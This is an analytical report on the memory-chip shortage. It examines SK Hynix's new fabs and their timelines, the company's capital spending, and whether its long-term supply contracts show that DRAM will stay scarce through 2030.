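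Memory makers were slow to start building again even after prices recovered. In November 2025, when SK Hynix had already sold nearly all of its 2026 output, TrendForce's *Memory Industry to Maintain Cautious CapEx in 2026* (2025) forecast that the industry's capital expenditure on DRAM would rise only 14%, from $53.7 billion in 2025 to $61.3 billion in 2026. Much of the money was going into better processes, taller stacks and HBM, so TrendForce expected little effect on the number of bits produced.

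IDC (2026) considers this restraint one of the causes of the shortage. It describes "deliberate supply discipline" among the large makers, who put newer processes and profit ahead of volume. On this view, the makers could have built earlier but chose not to. This is in tension with Kwak's explanation that capacity is limited, but both can be true. The makers chose restraint in 2024 and 2025, and a company that has put off a fab for two years can't recover the time.

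By autumn 2026 the restraint had weakened. 鲍 reported that Micron planned to spend about $25 billion in the first half of its 2027 fiscal year and more in the second, compared with the roughly $20 billion it had planned in December 2025 for all of fiscal 2026. Most of the increase is for buildings. A building started now will produce no wafers in 2027, and Micron presents the spending as a response to shortages in 2028 and later.

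### Why the gap could be widest in 2027

Kwak did not explain in detail why 2027 would be the worst year, so the reasons have to be inferred from the start dates of new fabs and published estimates of supply and demand.

The shortage would be worst in 2027 because demand is expected to grow for another full year before much new supply arrives. By then, memory makers will have used up most of the quick ways to raise output from existing fabs, and new fabs will add little before 2028. HBM will also take more wafers, and each generation displaces more conventional DRAM per bit than the last. TrendForce expects server shipments to grow faster in 2027 than the 17% it forecast for 2026, and each server to contain more memory.

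Supply in 2027 is easier to forecast than demand, because any fab that could affect it much is already under construction. TrendForce's forecast of 24% growth in DRAM bits could be too high if a fab starts late, or too low if yields improve quickly, but no decision made at the end of 2026 will change supply much.

Demand is much less certain. In the summer of 2026, Bank of America forecast that hyperscalers' capital expenditure would grow 35% in 2027, while TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) put growth at 50% for the large cloud companies. The South Korean broker KB Securities, cited in TechRadar's *The memory chip market is heading toward a severe shortage*, expected AI infrastructure spending to rise 60%, to $1.3 trillion.

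TrendForce expects memory to take up 47% of the cloud companies' capital expenditure in 2026 and 68% in 2027. For every $100 they spend in 2026, $47 goes on memory and $53 on everything else. Under the forecast, that $100 would grow to $150 in 2027, with $102 going on memory and $48 on everything else. The companies would have to buy more servers and data centres while spending 9% less on everything except memory. That is hard to believe, and it suggests that memory prices or orders will turn out lower than TrendForce assumed in August. TrendForce itself had warned in July that high prices might lead cloud companies to change their investment plans.

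Estimates of the gap vary widely. TrendForce put DRAM supply 1% to 2% below demand in 2026 and expected a wider gap in 2027. Chey estimated a shortage of more than 20%. Wccftech's *Memory Makers Will Only Meet 60% of DRAM Demand Through 2027* cited a Nikkei Asia report that makers would meet only 60% of demand by the end of 2027. The table shows how fast demand would have to grow to produce each gap, assuming a 1.5% shortfall in 2026 and 24% growth in supply.

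| Shortfall in 2027 | Growth in demand needed |
|---|---|
| 1.5% (no change) | 24% |
| 5% | 29% |
| 10% | 36% |
| 20% | 53% |
| 40% | 104% |

Demand would have to double in a year to get from TrendForce's starting point to Nikkei's figure, but Tech4Gamers' *DRAM Demand To Surge By 23% This Year* cites a research firm's estimate of 23% growth in 2026. So Nikkei's and TrendForce's estimates almost certainly measure different things. TrendForce probably counts what customers would buy at current prices, after phone and laptop makers have cut back. The larger figures make more sense if they include requests from customers who would take more memory if they could get it, and some of those requests may be inflated. A gap of 5% or 10% on TrendForce's measure would still hurt buyers, because many can't finish a product without memory and will pay a great deal to get it.

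TrendForce estimates that supply will grow 24% in 2027, about the same as the estimated growth in demand for 2026. Kwak's phrase "from the supply perspective" is ambiguous, but if he meant that supply would grow unusually slowly in 2027, this estimate doesn't support him. The case for 2027 works only if "worst" refers to the gap between supply and demand, and if demand grows even faster than supply.

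It also applies only to DRAM. TrendForce (2026) expected the NAND shortage to ease in the second half of 2027, and by November it was forecasting a surplus. NAND makers will raise output by 25% to 30% in 2027, according to *삼성·SK, 내년 낸드값 하락 전망…D램 상승 폭도 줄어* (권, 2026), while Chinese cloud companies are ordering fewer drives and makers of phones and computers are likely to put less storage in each device. NAND output will grow only slightly faster than DRAM supply, so demand explains most of the difference between the NAND surplus and the DRAM shortage. Kwak spoke of memory in general, but 2027 does not look like the worst year for NAND.

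Even for DRAM, some forecasters disagree that 2027 will be the worst year. *Memory shortage to ease in 2027 before chip growth hits 2029 wall* (Chiang, 2026) reports that the Chinese consultancy Sigmaintell expects the gap between memory supply and demand to narrow significantly in 2027 as DRAM capacity expands and demand changes. Micron, by contrast, expects both fiscal 2027 and fiscal 2028, which runs until about the end of August 2028, to be much tighter than fiscal 2026. Its chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, could not see when supply and demand would balance, even after counting the clean rooms the industry plans to add. If Mehrotra is right, 2028 could be as bad as 2027 or worse.

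TrendForce's price forecast suggests that the pressure will peak early. In November it expected ordinary DRAM prices to rise by 10% to 15% in the last quarter of 2026 but by no more than 5% in each of the last two quarters of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). TrendForce also forecast that DRAM revenue would grow by 69% in 2027, 권 reported. With 24% more bits, that implies an average price per bit about 36% higher than in 2026. Companies buying memory would therefore pay more in 2027 than in 2026, although most of the increase would have happened before 2027 began.

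The timing of the new fabs is therefore good evidence that DRAM will stay scarce for much of 2027. It is weaker evidence that 2027 will be worse than both 2026 and 2028, because that depends on how fast demand grows and how much new capacity arrives in 2028.

### What doubling capacity would achieve

If the industry doubled its wafer capacity in five years, capacity would grow by only 14.9% a year (1.149⁵ ≈ 2). To match the estimated 23% growth in demand for 2026, the number of bits per wafer would also have to grow by about 7% a year (1.149 × 1.07 ≈ 1.23).

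Whether makers can raise bits per wafer by 7% a year depends on how much new processes still add. TweakTown cites analysts who think production must grow by about 12% a year through 2027 to meet demand but expect only about 7.5%. These rates are so far below TrendForce's 24% that they probably refer to wafers, not bits. If so, each wafer would carry about 15% more bits in 2027 than in 2026 (1.24 divided by 1.075), even after the losses from moving wafers to HBM. At that rate, doubling the number of wafers in five years would raise bit output by about 32% a year, well above the 23%. The 7% therefore looks achievable, although this rough estimate combines figures from different sources and dates, and Micron's remarks about slower gains suggest that 15% is too high for the longer term.

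Doubling capacity could keep up with demand that grows as fast as it did in 2026, but it would fall behind if AI companies' orders grew by 30% or 40% a year. To close an existing gap, supply would have to grow faster than demand for several years.

The 23% yearly average also doesn't show when the new capacity arrives. If wafer capacity grows by only 7.5% in each of the first two years, it has to grow by 20% in each of the last three to double on time. With 7% more bits per wafer each year, memory supply would then grow by about 28% a year. Buyers would see little relief at first, and if demand had slowed by the time supply sped up, the result would be another glut.

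## What is SK Hynix doing to add supply?

SK Hynix has one new DRAM fab in production and another about to open. It has approved two more, whose first clean rooms are due in December 2028 and June 2029, and plans another two in the south-west of South Korea. It is also investing in two packaging plants, which will turn wafers into HBM but won't make wafers.

### M15X and the first Yongin fab

M15X, in Cheongju, is the only new fab that can add much to SK Hynix's output in 2027. SK Hynix announced it in 2024 as a factory for DRAM, including HBM, and planned to spend more than 20 trillion won and complete it in November 2025. The clean room opened slightly early, and the company planned to start processing wafers there in February 2026, according to Reuters' *SK Hynix speeds up new chip fab opening to meet memory demand* (2026). In October the company expected M15X to reach full capacity by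 the end of the year, Evertiq reported.

M15X should add more supply in 2027 than in 2026, because it will run at full capacity all year. But SK Hynix is using the extra capacity for HBM4, which yields far fewer bits per wafer than ordinary DRAM. Makers of laptops and phones will benefit only if M15X lets the company keep more of its older lines on ordinary memory.

The larger project is in Yongin, 40 km south of Seoul, where SK Hynix plans four fabs. The planned investment there has grown from 120 trillion won in 2024 to 600 trillion won, or about $400 billion. In January 2026 Sungsoo Ryu, the head of SK Hynix America, told Reuters that the first fab would open in February 2027, three months early. A month later, The Asia Business Daily reported in *Another 21.6 Trillion Won Poured In... SK hynix Bets 31 Trillion Won* that the company had added 21.6 trillion won to the 9.4 trillion it committed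 in July 2024. The new money pays for five more clean rooms by the end of 2030, according to The Korea Times' *SK hynix adds $15 bil. investment to Yongin cluster* (2026). The 31 trillion won total covers the building but not the chipmaking equipment.

By early November 2026, the first phase of this fab was 85.58% complete, according to *골조 끝낸 SK하이닉스 용인 1기 팹, 내년 4분기 첫 양산…'트리니티팹'도 베일 벗었다* (이, 2026). Builders had finished the frame and were working on the interior, exterior and electrical systems. The wastewater plant and underground reservoir were more than 99% complete, and the building that will supply cooling and other utilities was about 90% complete. On the second phase, due in June 2028, builders had finished the foundations and started the frame.

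The fab's first clean room opens in February 2027, but engineers then have to install the equipment, and the first mass-produced wafers will ship only in the fourth quarter. SK Hynix has described 2027 as the year when the first phase goes into full-scale operation, which could suggest a full year's output, but buyers will get three months of early production at best. The fab will add almost nothing to supply in the year that Kwak expects to be the worst.

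It could add a lot of supply afterwards. Ryu would not give Reuters a figure for its capacity, but analysts estimated that it would be comparable to that of the company's current Icheon complex, which has several factories. That estimate presumably includes the clean rooms that won't be ready until 2029 or 2030.

### The second Yongin fab and M17

In August 2026 the board approved two more fabs at a combined cost of 54.3 trillion won, or about $38 billion, according to Evertiq's *SK hynix invests $38 billion in chip plants in South Korea* (2026). Y2, the second Yongin fab, will cost 35.2 trillion won and make DRAM, including HBM. Construction starts in July 2027, the first clean room opens in June 2029, and spending continues until October 2031. M17, in Cheongju, will cost 19.1 trillion won and make NAND. Work there starts in February 2027, and the first clean room opens in December 2028.

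These dates are for opening the clean rooms, and wafers ship later. At the first Yongin fab, SK Hynix is allowing eight to ten months between the two. With the same delay, M17 would start shipping between August and October 2029, and Y2 between February and April 2030. Y2 would still be increasing its output for much of 2030, the last year in the company's official shortage forecast.

SK Hynix chose Cheongju for M17 because it could build there fastest. The campus already has three fabs, and their power and water connections should speed up construction, according to Cleanroom Technology's *SK hynix approves $38bn investment in two new memory fabs*. But M17 is scheduled to take 22 months from ground-breaking to clean room, only one month less than the much larger Y2, so most of its lead over Y2 comes from starting five months sooner.

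M17 also won't add to the supply of DRAM, where the shortage is expected to last longest. TrendForce already forecasts a NAND surplus for 2027. SK Hynix presumably expects demand for storage to recover by 2029, perhaps because AI systems will keep more of their caches on drives.

SK Hynix now wants to finish all four Yongin fabs by 2033 instead of 2045. Wang (2026) reported in *SK Hynix accelerates Yongin fab timeline by 12 years* that the company announced this in June 2026 and warned that even faster construction would not be enough to meet AI demand. The new schedule is part of a plan to spend 1,100 trillion won, about $710 billion, at three sites in South Korea: 600 trillion at Yongin, 400 trillion in the south-west and 100 trillion at Cheongju.

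The plan's 1,100 trillion won is spread over decades, so it is a poor guide to supply before 2030. Approved projects give a better idea. In March 2026, Digital Today put the total for M15X, the first Yongin fab, the Cheongju packaging plant and an order for lithography machines at 82 trillion won. The August decision raised that to about 136 trillion won, roughly an eighth of the planned amount.

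### Packaging in Cheongju and Indiana

The Cheongju packaging plant, P&T7, will cost 19 trillion won including equipment. SK Hynix had spent only 0.1 trillion won of that by the end of May 2026. It plans to spend 13.6 trillion won (72%) in 2029 and 2030, so any large effect on HBM output is several years away.

SK Hynix's first plant in the United States, in West Lafayette, Indiana, will also package HBM. The company is spending more than $4 billion on the plant and broke ground on 27 August 2026. It plans to complete the clean room in October 2028 and start mass production in the second half of 2029. The plant will employ about 1,000 people and include a research centre for packaging work with Purdue University. Kwak told reporters at the groundbreaking ceremony that demand had become much stronger since SK Hynix announced the project in 2024, Seong reported.

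Hwang puts the plant's expected capacity at several hundred thousand wafers a year. These wafers will come from Korea already processed, so the plant is not a new fab, and adding its capacity to the output of M15X or Yongin would count the same wafers twice.

SK Hynix still needs these plants to turn its wafers into finished HBM. But more packaging capacity can make ordinary memory scarcer if it lets the company move wafers from ordinary DRAM to HBM.

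### The 400 trillion won programme in the south-west

SK Hynix and Samsung have each agreed to invest 400 trillion won, about $266 billion, in new fabs in south-west Korea. The investment is part of a government plan to double the country's memory capacity within five years, Yang and Li reported. Each company will build two fabs around the military airport in Gwangju. Site preparation is due to start in 2027 and construction in 2028, with the first mass production in June 2030, according to 권 (2026), in *최태원 SK 회장, 광주 반도체 부지 첫 방문…"전력·용수 늦어도 먼저 착공*.

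The site isn't ready for construction. Domestic flights have to move to another airport, the air force has to move its operations, and the government has to lift the military restrictions on the land. The fabs also need 3.1 gigawatts of electricity by the end of 2028 and eventually 6.3 gigawatts, as well as an initial 150,000 tonnes of water a day. To save time, the local government wants to release about a quarter of the site first.

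SK Hynix seems serious about the project. It held nine rounds of talks with the local government between July and September and asked for as much land as possible (이, 2026, *SK는 부지·삼성은 속도 각기 다른 전략… 호남 반도체 투자 구체화*). The local government hoped to sign an agreement in October. Chey visited on 9 October and promised to spare no expense and to start construction even if the power and water were late, but he did not give a starting date.

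June 2030 looks optimistic. Y2 will take 23 months from ground-breaking to clean room, and the first Yongin fab will take another eight to ten months from clean room to first wafers. At that pace, even a fab started on 1 January 2028 would not ship wafers until between August and October 2030. A start in mid-2028 is more likely, and would delay the first wafers until 2031.

The government's five-year period for the doubling ends in mid-2031, when the south-western fabs would have been running for a year at most, so nearly all of the increase would have to come from other sites, such as Yongin and Samsung's existing campuses. The south-western fabs are more relevant to Kwak's claim that demand will exceed the company's capacity "even beyond 2030", because that is when they could add significant supply.

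### A fab outside Korea

In July Kwak told Reuters that SK Hynix was considering the United States, Japan and Southeast Asia for a future wafer fab. The site would need enough land, electricity, water and skilled workers, as well as competitive manufacturing costs. He said the company was still working out which location would give it the greatest business advantage, and that "nothing has been decided yet".

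SK Hynix's position was much the same in Indiana seven weeks later. Kwak said he was open to any place that could offer enough water, power, skilled people and subsidies. Subsidies were new to the list, perhaps added with the American officials at the ceremony in mind. He did not rule out a wafer fab in the United States, but he named no site. Both fabs that the board approved in August are in Korea.

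A foreign fab would not help much before 2030. If Chey is right that new wafer capacity takes four to five years, a decision at the end of 2026 would produce the first chips between late 2030 and late 2031. SK Hynix would also have to find engineers for the fab while it needs them for Yongin.

### What the money is for

The Nasdaq listing raised $26.5 billion, or about $26.2 billion after costs. That is roughly 40 trillion won. SK hynix's *Prospectus* (2026) assigns the money to three projects, which will cost more than the listing brought in:

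| Project | Remaining cost (trillion won) | Spending or delivery | Adds wafers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Yongin fab, without equipment | 26.6 | Mostly 2026 to 2028 | Yes |
| P&T7 packaging plant, with equipment | 18.9 | Mostly 2029 and 2030 | No |
| EUV scanners | 11.9 | Delivery by December 2027 | Not by themselves |

EUV scanners use extreme ultraviolet light to print very fine patterns on a wafer. SK Hynix can use them to equip a new clean room or to move an existing line to a newer process that produces more bits per wafer.

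The three projects cost 57.4 trillion won in total, so the listing pays for about 70%. The company expects to cover the rest from its own cash flow and borrowing. A third of the total is for packaging. The company reserved the right to change these plans if the market changes.

SK Hynix could probably have paid for all of this without selling shares. Its operating profit in the third quarter of 2026 alone was 83.3 trillion won, about twice what the listing raised. Jing Jie Yu, an analyst at Morningstar, saw the share sale mainly as a way to close the valuation gap between Korean and American memory companies. Having the cash in hand still has some value, though, because the building programme runs to 2030 and memory profits can disappear within a year.

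Capital expenditure is rising quickly. SK Hynix spent roughly 30 trillion won in 2025 and plans to spend at least 40 trillion in 2026, Ganglani reported. In August, managers raised their 2026 guidance to the high 40 trillions, according to S&P Global (2026). They expect a significant increase in 2027 but have not given a figure. Even the raised 2026 figure is well below the operating profit of that one quarter.

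Much of the remaining cash will go to shareholders. SK Hynix announced a 40 trillion won share buyback earlier in the year, and in October it said it would return 100 trillion won (about $75 billion) to shareholders in total. The buyback alone is about as large as the amount the company raised on Nasdaq, which supports Yu's view that raising money was not the main reason for the listing.

A large part of the 100 trillion won comes from one-off gains on the company's stake in Kioxia, the Japanese NAND maker. Kwak said the principle was "to share the majority of the gains from successful strategic investments", which is a reasonable way to treat a windfall. But the sum is nearly twice the cost of Y2 and M17, so a customer who can't get enough memory may well ask why the company isn't building more.

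SK Hynix has dropped the listing of Solidigm, its American NAND subsidiary. The share sale was meant to fund an expansion of Solidigm's production. Kwak blamed the decision on volatile markets and the fall in chip stocks. Ganglani described the listing as postponed, so the company may return to it. SK Hynix has more than enough money to fund the expansion itself. The decision does not affect the DRAM shortage.

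### Could SK Hynix build faster?

IDC complained about "deliberate supply discipline" among the large memory makers in general, and SK Hynix's accounts offer some support for the complaint. The company earns far more than it invests and will start building Y2 eleven months after approving it. It also intends to hold back part of the capacity it is building until it is sure of the demand.

Finance chief Kim Woo-hyun said on the October call that SK Hynix will put up the buildings at Yongin and M17 ahead of schedule but open the clean rooms in stages, according to 정 and 황 (2026), in *[IR] SK하닉 "신규 팹 건설 일정 앞당겨…클린룸, 단계별 오픈*. The company will prepare the basic infrastructure in advance, then install equipment and increase production in line with demand.

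The building takes the longest, so a company that waits until it is certain of demand before starting one will be years late. Equipment is quicker to install, but once it is in place, the owner has a strong incentive to keep it running even at low prices. If demand weakened in 2028, an empty clean room would cost SK Hynix some money, but a fully equipped one would add to the glut.

Yang and Li reported that the government's plan to double capacity has worried some investors because it could leave the companies more exposed in a downturn. That fear is understandable given SK Hynix's heavy loss in 2023.

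Kim gave another reason why spending may not lead directly to more supply. It is getting harder to raise output by shrinking the cells, so the investment also has to provide space for newer processes and more valuable products. Some of the new clean-room space may therefore be used to make the same number of wafers with more advanced processes.

The criticism doesn't hold for 2027, since it is too late to build another fab for that year. It is much stronger for 2028 to 2030, when output will depend partly on how quickly SK Hynix chooses to equip its buildings, so the company's forecast of a shortage through 2030 rests partly on its own decisions.

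The policy also suggests that the company is less certain than its forecast sounds. If managers were sure that demand would exceed the company's capacity until after 2030, they would have little reason to keep the equipment decisions open. Kwak said in August that nobody could know exactly how long the shortage would last, which fits this caution better than his July interviews do.

### When the new capacity arrives

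SK Hynix has not given monthly wafer figures for these fabs, so the new capacity can be dated, but its size can only be estimated roughly. Between the start of 2028 and the end of 2029, nearly all of the company's new DRAM capacity will be in one building, the first Yongin fab. The table is current as of early December 2026. Dates with "about" are estimates that assume eight to ten months between clean room and first shipment, as at the first Yongin fab.

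| Period | Fab | First clean room | First output | Size and state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2028 | M15X, Cheongju (DRAM) | October 2025 | 2026 | Full capacity due by the end of 2026 |
| Before 2028 | First Yongin fab, first phase | February 2027 | Fourth quarter of 2027 | 85.58% built; very little output before 2028 |
| 2028 and 2029 | First Yongin fab, further clean rooms | In stages; second phase complete in June 2028 | From 2028, depending on equipment | Whole fab may match the present Icheon complex |
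| 2028 and 2029 | M17, Cheongju (NAND) | December 2028 | About autumn 2029 | 680,000 m² of floor space; not started |
| 2030 and later | Second Yongin fab, Y2 (DRAM) | June 2029 | About spring 2030 | 1.13 million m² of floor space; not started |
| 2030 and later | Two fabs in the south-west | No date | June 2030 (official target) | Site not yet cleared |
| 2030 and later | Third and fourth Yongin fabs | No date | No date | Construction due to finish by 2033 |

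## Do the long-term contracts show that the shortage will last?

Kwak's main evidence for a long shortage was that customers were signing contracts for years ahead because they expected memory to stay scarce. This is better evidence than another supplier's forecast, since an AI company that signs knows its own plans and puts its own money at risk. The contracts make it likely that SK Hynix will sell much of its output in 2027 and 2028. But they are weak evidence that memory will still be scarce in 2030, because a buyer can have good reasons to sign even if it thinks the shortage will probably end sooner.

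### What the customers have agreed to

SK Hynix had completed 10 long-term agreements when it published its second-quarter results on 29 July 2026, according to TrendForce's *SK hynix Posts Record 2Q Results but Misses Estimates* (2026). By 28 October it had 14, including some with large cloud companies. The agreements usually run for five years. Some customers are already discussing an extension, and SK Hynix said that customers were asking for longer cooperation, according to 권's *SK하이닉스 "14곳과 장기공급계약…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"* (2026).

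The agreements include deposits and commitments to buy memory over several years. Prices follow the market within an agreed range, Evertiq reported, and the details vary by customer and product. In July the managers would not say how much of their sales the agreements covered. In October they said the agreements covered more than half of production capacity for 2027 and 2028, Nam wrote.

The claim that DRAM and HBM are in effect sold out through 2029 counts purchases that customers are still discussing as well as signed agreements (박, 2026, *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 물량 사실상 완판"*). The managers think these purchases are very likely to go ahead because they come from customers' specific plans, 董 reported. But the company also intends to keep the contracted share at a similar level in later years and adjust how it uses the rest of its capacity as the market changes. Nearly half of the "sold out"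 output may therefore have no long-term commitment.

### Who gains when the price moves

SK Hynix has not published its price ranges. Suppose a memory module costs $100 when a contract begins, and the contract price can move between $80 and $120.

| Market price | Contract price | Who gains | SK Hynix's average price with half its output under contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| $150 | $120 | The buyer saves $30 | $135 |
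| $110 | $110 | Neither | $110 |
| $50 | $80 | SK Hynix earns $30 more | $65 |

If the market price halves, a company that sells everything at market prices loses half its revenue per module. With half its output under this contract, SK Hynix would lose only 35%. In return, it gives up $30 on each contracted module when the market price reaches $150.

SK Hynix may already have given up some revenue under its long-term agreements. Its second-quarter operating profit was 60.5 trillion won, below the 64 trillion analysts had expected. TrendForce reported that analysts cited by Reuters partly blamed the shortfall on cautious price increases, particularly under those agreements.

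According to Huxiu's *存储行业的定价权正在经历一次系统性重组* (2026), however, Goldman Sachs compared four memory makers in August and found that SK Hynix's contracts had no price ceiling. If so, the buyer in the first row pays the full $150, and only the seller has any protection. That is hard to reconcile with the "range" that the company described in October, but the terms vary between customers, so some contracts may have a ceiling and others may not.

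How long the price range lasts also matters. *삼성·SK·마이크론의 '메모리 5년 계약' 시대의 다른 셈 법* (박, 2026) cites industry sources who said that memory makers and customers renegotiate prices every year or half-year. If they reset the minimum price each time, the minimum protects SK Hynix from a sudden drop but not from several bad years.

### Why a buyer might sign without expecting a long shortage

A buyer risks less if the minimum price is far below the market price when it signs. Sandisk's eight long-term agreements guarantee the company at least $93.9 billion over a little more than four years, Huxiu reported. That is roughly $20 billion a year, nearly half of Sandisk's annual revenue at the time, even though the minimum prices are well below the market. A customer could therefore expect prices to fall and still sign, as long as it didn't expect them to collapse.

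Buyers also sign long-term contracts to insure themselves against a shortage. Money Weekly's *AI業者與記憶體廠商簽訂長約* (2026) points out that one missing type of memory can leave billions of dollars' worth of AI processors and data centre equipment idle. Suppose a contract costs the buyer an extra $30 per module in a glut, as in the table, while going without the module in a shortage costs it $300 in idle equipment. Signing pays off if the chance of a shortage is above about 9% (30 ÷ 330). The $300 is invented, but the equipment left idle can easily cost many times more than the missing module. A company that expected plenty of memory in 2029 could therefore still sensibly sign a five-year contract.

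The customers' beliefs aren't independent of SK Hynix's either, because customers learn about future supply largely from the few companies that sell memory chips. If Kwak's warnings persuade customers to sign, their contracts aren't separate evidence that the warnings are right. The suppliers also have the stronger negotiating position and can ask for a long commitment in return for building capacity, so a customer who signs for five years doesn't necessarily expect the shortage to last that long.

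Many of the customers are betting on the same growth in AI, so the 14 contracts are not 14 separate forecasts. If AI grows less than they expect, several of them will probably want less memory at the same time.

### Are customers ordering more than they need?

If a buyer needs 100 modules and expects SK Hynix to fill half of its request, it has a reason to ask for 200. If every customer did this, requests would be twice the supply even though everyone got what they needed. So the ratio of requests to supply that SK Hynix reported in October, more than two to one, is hard to interpret. Customers can also double order, making the same request to Samsung and Micron and dropping whichever they don't need.

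Deposits and purchase commitments make double ordering expensive, so signed contracts are a better guide to demand than requests. But a customer can still overestimate its own needs. Money Weekly warned that AI companies could end up with expensive stock and heavy purchase obligations if they sign for too much.

On the October call, analysts asked about reports that some large customers would use HBM stacks with 8 layers instead of 12. The managers said that this lets customers build more AI processors from a limited supply of HBM, 董 reported. Inflated requests can't easily explain such a switch, because a customer that accepts shorter stacks gives up some memory per processor, and it would have little reason to do that just to keep its place in the queue. This is good evidence that HBM is scarce now, but not much evidence that it will still be scarce in 2030.

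The contracts could even help cause a glut if customers have signed for more than they need, because SK Hynix would then build too much as well. Song Hyun-jong, the company's head of corporate strategy, said in July that it was expanding based on demand it could see through its partnerships and long-term agreements, according to Money Today's *SK Hynix Secures Demand Visibility Through Five-Year Long-Term Supply Contract* (2026). Song thought this made oversupply less likely, but that is true only if customers have judged their needs correctly.

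### Why a seller that feared a glut would want contracts too

A supplier that feared a glut would want customers to commit to volumes and minimum prices while memory was still scarce, whereas one that was sure of a shortage until 2030 could sell at each quarter's market price. *SK海力士CEO：2027年将迎来史上最严重存储芯片短缺* (杨) describes SK Hynix's contracts as a hedge against future oversupply. According to *SK하이닉스 "LTA 통상 5년…예치금도 포함해 투자 안정성 확보* (권, 2026), the company said in July that it wanted to limit falls in its earnings.

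Samsung wants long-term contracts for 60% to 70% of its memory supply, partly to secure customers before the Chinese maker CXMT catches up, according to *삼성, 메모리 '5년 계약' 시대 연다…CXMT 추격에 고객부터 선점* (조, 2026). Such contracts would make sense even if Samsung expected more competition and lower prices.

SK Hynix chose to leave nearly half of its capacity outside the contracts, which suggests its managers are somewhat confident that prices won't fall soon. If they expected a drop, they would probably try to cover at least as much as Samsung.

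### How earlier contracts held up

Memory makers have little experience with binding multi-year contracts. Micron's Mehrotra said in August that the industry's old "long-term" agreements were misnamed, because they lasted only 12 months and were effectively handshake deals (박, 2026, *마이크론 회장이 밝힌 '메모리 장기공급계약'의 비밀*). Huxiu reported that long-term agreements covered only 20% to 30% of the industry's output between 2023 and 2025. The 2023 price collapse is therefore a poor test of the new contracts.

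Micron's new agreements are much stricter. Customers have to pay for the agreed volume whether they take it or not, and Mehrotra said the agreements have no exit clause. Micron has 16 of them, backed by $22 billion in deposits and other financial commitments. Fourteen of the agreements have a combined minimum value of about $100 billion, and the $22 billion is roughly a fifth of that amount.

A deposit of that size deters a customer from breaking the contract only if the market price doesn't fall too far. In the earlier example, the deposit is $16 per module, a fifth of the $80 minimum price. If the market price falls to $70, breaking the contract saves the buyer $10 per module but costs it the $16 deposit, so it keeps buying. Below $64, the buyer saves more than the deposit by leaving, and the seller has to rely on the courts or on the buyer's fear of upsetting one of its few suppliers.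 SK Hynix has not disclosed how large its deposits are.

Some customers have paid in advance. Samsung's contract liabilities, which include payments for goods it has not yet delivered, rose by 8.5 trillion won in the second quarter to 23.6 trillion won. In *삼성전자 계약부채 8.5조 급증…글로벌 고객, 메모리 '선점'*, 박 (2026) attributes much of the increase to memory contracts, though Samsung has not confirmed the amount.

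Makers of electric car batteries also signed large long-term contracts during a boom, and several did not last. LG Energy Solution's contracts with Ford (9.6 trillion won) and another customer, FBPS (3.9 trillion won), ended early, according to 박 (2026), in *배터리의 LTA와 무엇이 다른가…AI가 바꾼 메모리 공급계약*. Ford and SK On, another Korean battery maker, had to change how their North American battery joint venture operated. Weaker demand for electric cars and changes in government policy were the main causes.

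Roh Geun-chang, head of research at Hyundai Motor Securities, thinks memory is different from batteries because car buyers determine battery demand, while cloud companies plan their data centres years ahead. This difference is real, but Ford had long-term plans too, and cloud companies can cut their budgets if AI earns less than they hope. Edaily's *메모리 장기계약 '봇물'* (2026) quotes a warning that the rush into five-year memory contracts is not simply good news and that the details need close attention.

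### Does designing memory with the customer help?

In August, Kwak saw no clear signs of a downturn, according to Borecraft's *SK hynix CEO says the memory shortage runs through the end* (2026). He expected the next downturn to be milder than past ones because developing AI memory jointly with customers makes their demand easier to predict.

The argument is strongest for HBM. 박 (2026) reports in *SK하이닉스 "내년 HBM 가격·물량 협의 완료…HBM4 가치 반영* that SK Hynix has already agreed volumes and prices for 2027 with its main HBM customers. But SK Hynix learns more from joint development about which product a customer will want than about how many it will buy. The possible switch from 12 layers to 8 also shows that a customer can change its plans late. If a customer cancels an order for HBM made to its own design, SK Hynix may struggle to sell those chips to anyone else.

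Kwak's argument hardly applies to standard server DRAM (currently DDR5), which drove SK Hynix's growth in the third quarter, because customers can buy it from rivals. The company knows about future demand for this memory mostly from the contracts themselves, so customisation gives no additional reason to trust them. Samsung seems to see the same risk, since it includes minimum prices in its contracts for standard memory to protect its investments.

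### What is left for everyone else

Contracts also change who bears the shortage. Suppose customers want 100 units of memory and makers can supply only 90, so the total shortage is 10 units however the supply is divided. If everyone shares the shortage equally, each buyer gets 10% less. If contracts guarantee 50 units to large customers, the other buyers receive 40 of the 50 they wanted, a cut of 20%. If contracts guarantee 65 units, the others receive 25 of 35, a cut of 29%.

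Smaller buyers are already struggling. A Japanese distributor has stopped accepting new customers because it can't fully supply its existing ones (Wang, 2026, *Japanese distributor turns away new customers as DDR5 prices double*). The head of Team Group, a Taiwanese memory module maker, expects that in 2027 "even money can't buy goods" (Herbst, 2026, *Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will be so bad*). Memory now makes up 60% of the phone maker Fairphone's material costs, and some small device makers have to test for fake chips (Tom's Hardware, *AI-induced memory shortage is changing how devices are built*).

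Larger device makers can try to secure memory through long-term contracts. 신 (2026) reported in November, in *애플도 '메모리 줄서기'*, that Apple has signed a long-term DRAM contract with Samsung. But minimum prices in such contracts could keep the cost of phones and computers high even after the market price of memory falls.

Memory sold under long-term contracts leaves less to trade on the open market. Han Dong-hee, an analyst at SK Securities, thinks this could push spot prices up, according to 박's article on batteries. Spot prices may therefore make memory look scarcer than it is overall. They could also fall faster in a downturn, because customers with contracts would still have to take their agreed volumes and might resell what they didn't need. Small buyers without contracts would then be the first to get cheaper memory.

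## How did the press and the markets react?

Kwak's forecast came out on the day of the Nasdaq listing, so many readers came across it in stories about SK Hynix's shares. Financial outlets mostly covered what it meant for shareholders, while hardware sites focused on computer buyers. The shares rose about 13% in New York that day, then fell by a record amount in Seoul on the next trading day. By early December they were more than 40% below their price before the listing, although the company had reported record profits in the meantime.

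### How the press presented the forecast

Yang and Li wrote that some investors thought the AI boom was near a turning point, after reports that Apple wanted to buy some of its chips from Chinese suppliers and that Meta was looking to sell AI computing capacity it didn't need. The Meta report is more troubling for Kwak's forecast, since a company with spare computing power has less reason to buy servers and the memory inside them. For the opposite view, Yang and Li cited Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who had said in June that AI memory would be short for several years. Huang knows what Nvidia plans to order, though he also has an interest in investors believing that AI demand will last.

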